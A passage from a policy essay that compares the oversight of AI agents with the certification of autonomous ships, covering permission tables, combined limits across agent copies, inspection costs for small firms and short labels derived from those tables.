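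Each ship has its own certificate, but a company can start twenty copies of an agent in a minute. With a limit of 100 records per change, twenty copies could together alter 2,000 records before anyone noticed a mistake. The table therefore needs limits on all copies combined as well as on each copy.

Cars seem a better comparison in this respect, because the British government can authorise a feature that is nearly identical in thousands of vehicles. But those vehicles will drive on roads with shared rules and familiar hazards, whereas two shops that buy the same agent can connect it to completely different systems, and either can add a new tool in an afternoon. Approving the product alone would not cover these differences, so each shop would still have to describe how it uses the agent.

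Finally, agents can call other agents. A ship's record lists every approved control centre, but an agent may find another company's agent online and give it part of the job. IMDA warns that testing agents one by one may not show how they will behave together. For example, one agent might offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another blocks them to protect revenue. A shop could allow its agent to call only agents on an approved list, but the agent would then lose some of the flexibility the shop is paying for.

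Some of the differences make agents easier to regulate than ships. A surveyor has to visit a ship, but a script can check an agent's permissions in seconds and repeat the check every night. Full-scale tests at sea are slow and expensive, while the shop can run its agent thousands of times on a copy of the website. The shop can also keep a complete log of what the agent did, often far more cheaply than a ship can record a voyage. The Code requires ships to keep such data for at least 30 days.

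### Who would inspect, and what it would cost

Countries that register ships have maritime authorities and classification societies with trained surveyors, but agents have no equivalent. Under the AI Act, the provider first decides whether its system is high-risk, and national authorities supervise that decision. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also assesses its own compliance. The shop's maintenance agent would probably not be high-risk, so no official would routinely read its table.

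Some large companies review agents internally. At PwC Singapore, one team builds an agent that drafts reports, and a separate risk team advises on its access and controls. A company with three engineers can't split these roles, and the person who fills in the table may also approve the agent's releases.

The burden would also be heavier for small firms. Suppose the table takes 20 hours to write and an hour a week to maintain, or about 70 hours in the first year. That is roughly 1.5% of the engineers' working time at a company with three engineers, but only 0.015% at one with 300. The larger company probably has more agents to describe, but it can reuse much of the work. An outside inspection would add a fee, which a small firm might find harder to manage than the staff time.

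Developers could reduce the burden by filling in what they know, such as the agent's default permissions and the tests it has passed. The shop would add its own systems, approvers and limits. IMDA already advises buyers to ask suppliers about an agent's capabilities and how it handles data. The AI Act is a partial precedent because it lets small firms provide simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems. The European Union's Omnibus also added small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms, to the businesses that the Act's support for innovation should focus on.

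Inspecting every agent would be excessive. A regulator could require an outside review before deployment only for agents that can cause serious and irreversible harm, such as those that control industrial equipment or make large payments. For other agents, companies would keep a table on file and produce it after an incident or for a random check. A false entry would be easier to prove than a wrong autonomy level. If the table rules out deletions and the logs record one, the company can't defend itself by arguing about definitions.

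### A short label that leads to the table

A short label could still help people find the tables they need. MSD does something similar internally, sorting its agents into five levels of agency based on their permissions, their data and the human oversight they receive. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an established impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to specialists in the company's computer systems. The level determines who examines an agent and how thoroughly, so a reviewer can still discover that the level is wrong.

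MSD's levels combine several factors, so two agents can reach the same level for different reasons. A label for the shop's agent could be more informative without being much longer: "changes live code and customer records; a person approves; last reviewed 3 November 2026". An insurer could search for every agent that changes customer records and read only those agents' tables.

The label should follow from the table by a fixed rule, as body mass index follows from height and weight. The shop then couldn't choose a more convenient label without falsifying the table. People may still copy the label into contracts and insurance forms without the table, as happened when shipowners had to declare a "degree of autonomy". A contract could limit the harm by including the table and stating that the table prevails if the two disagree.
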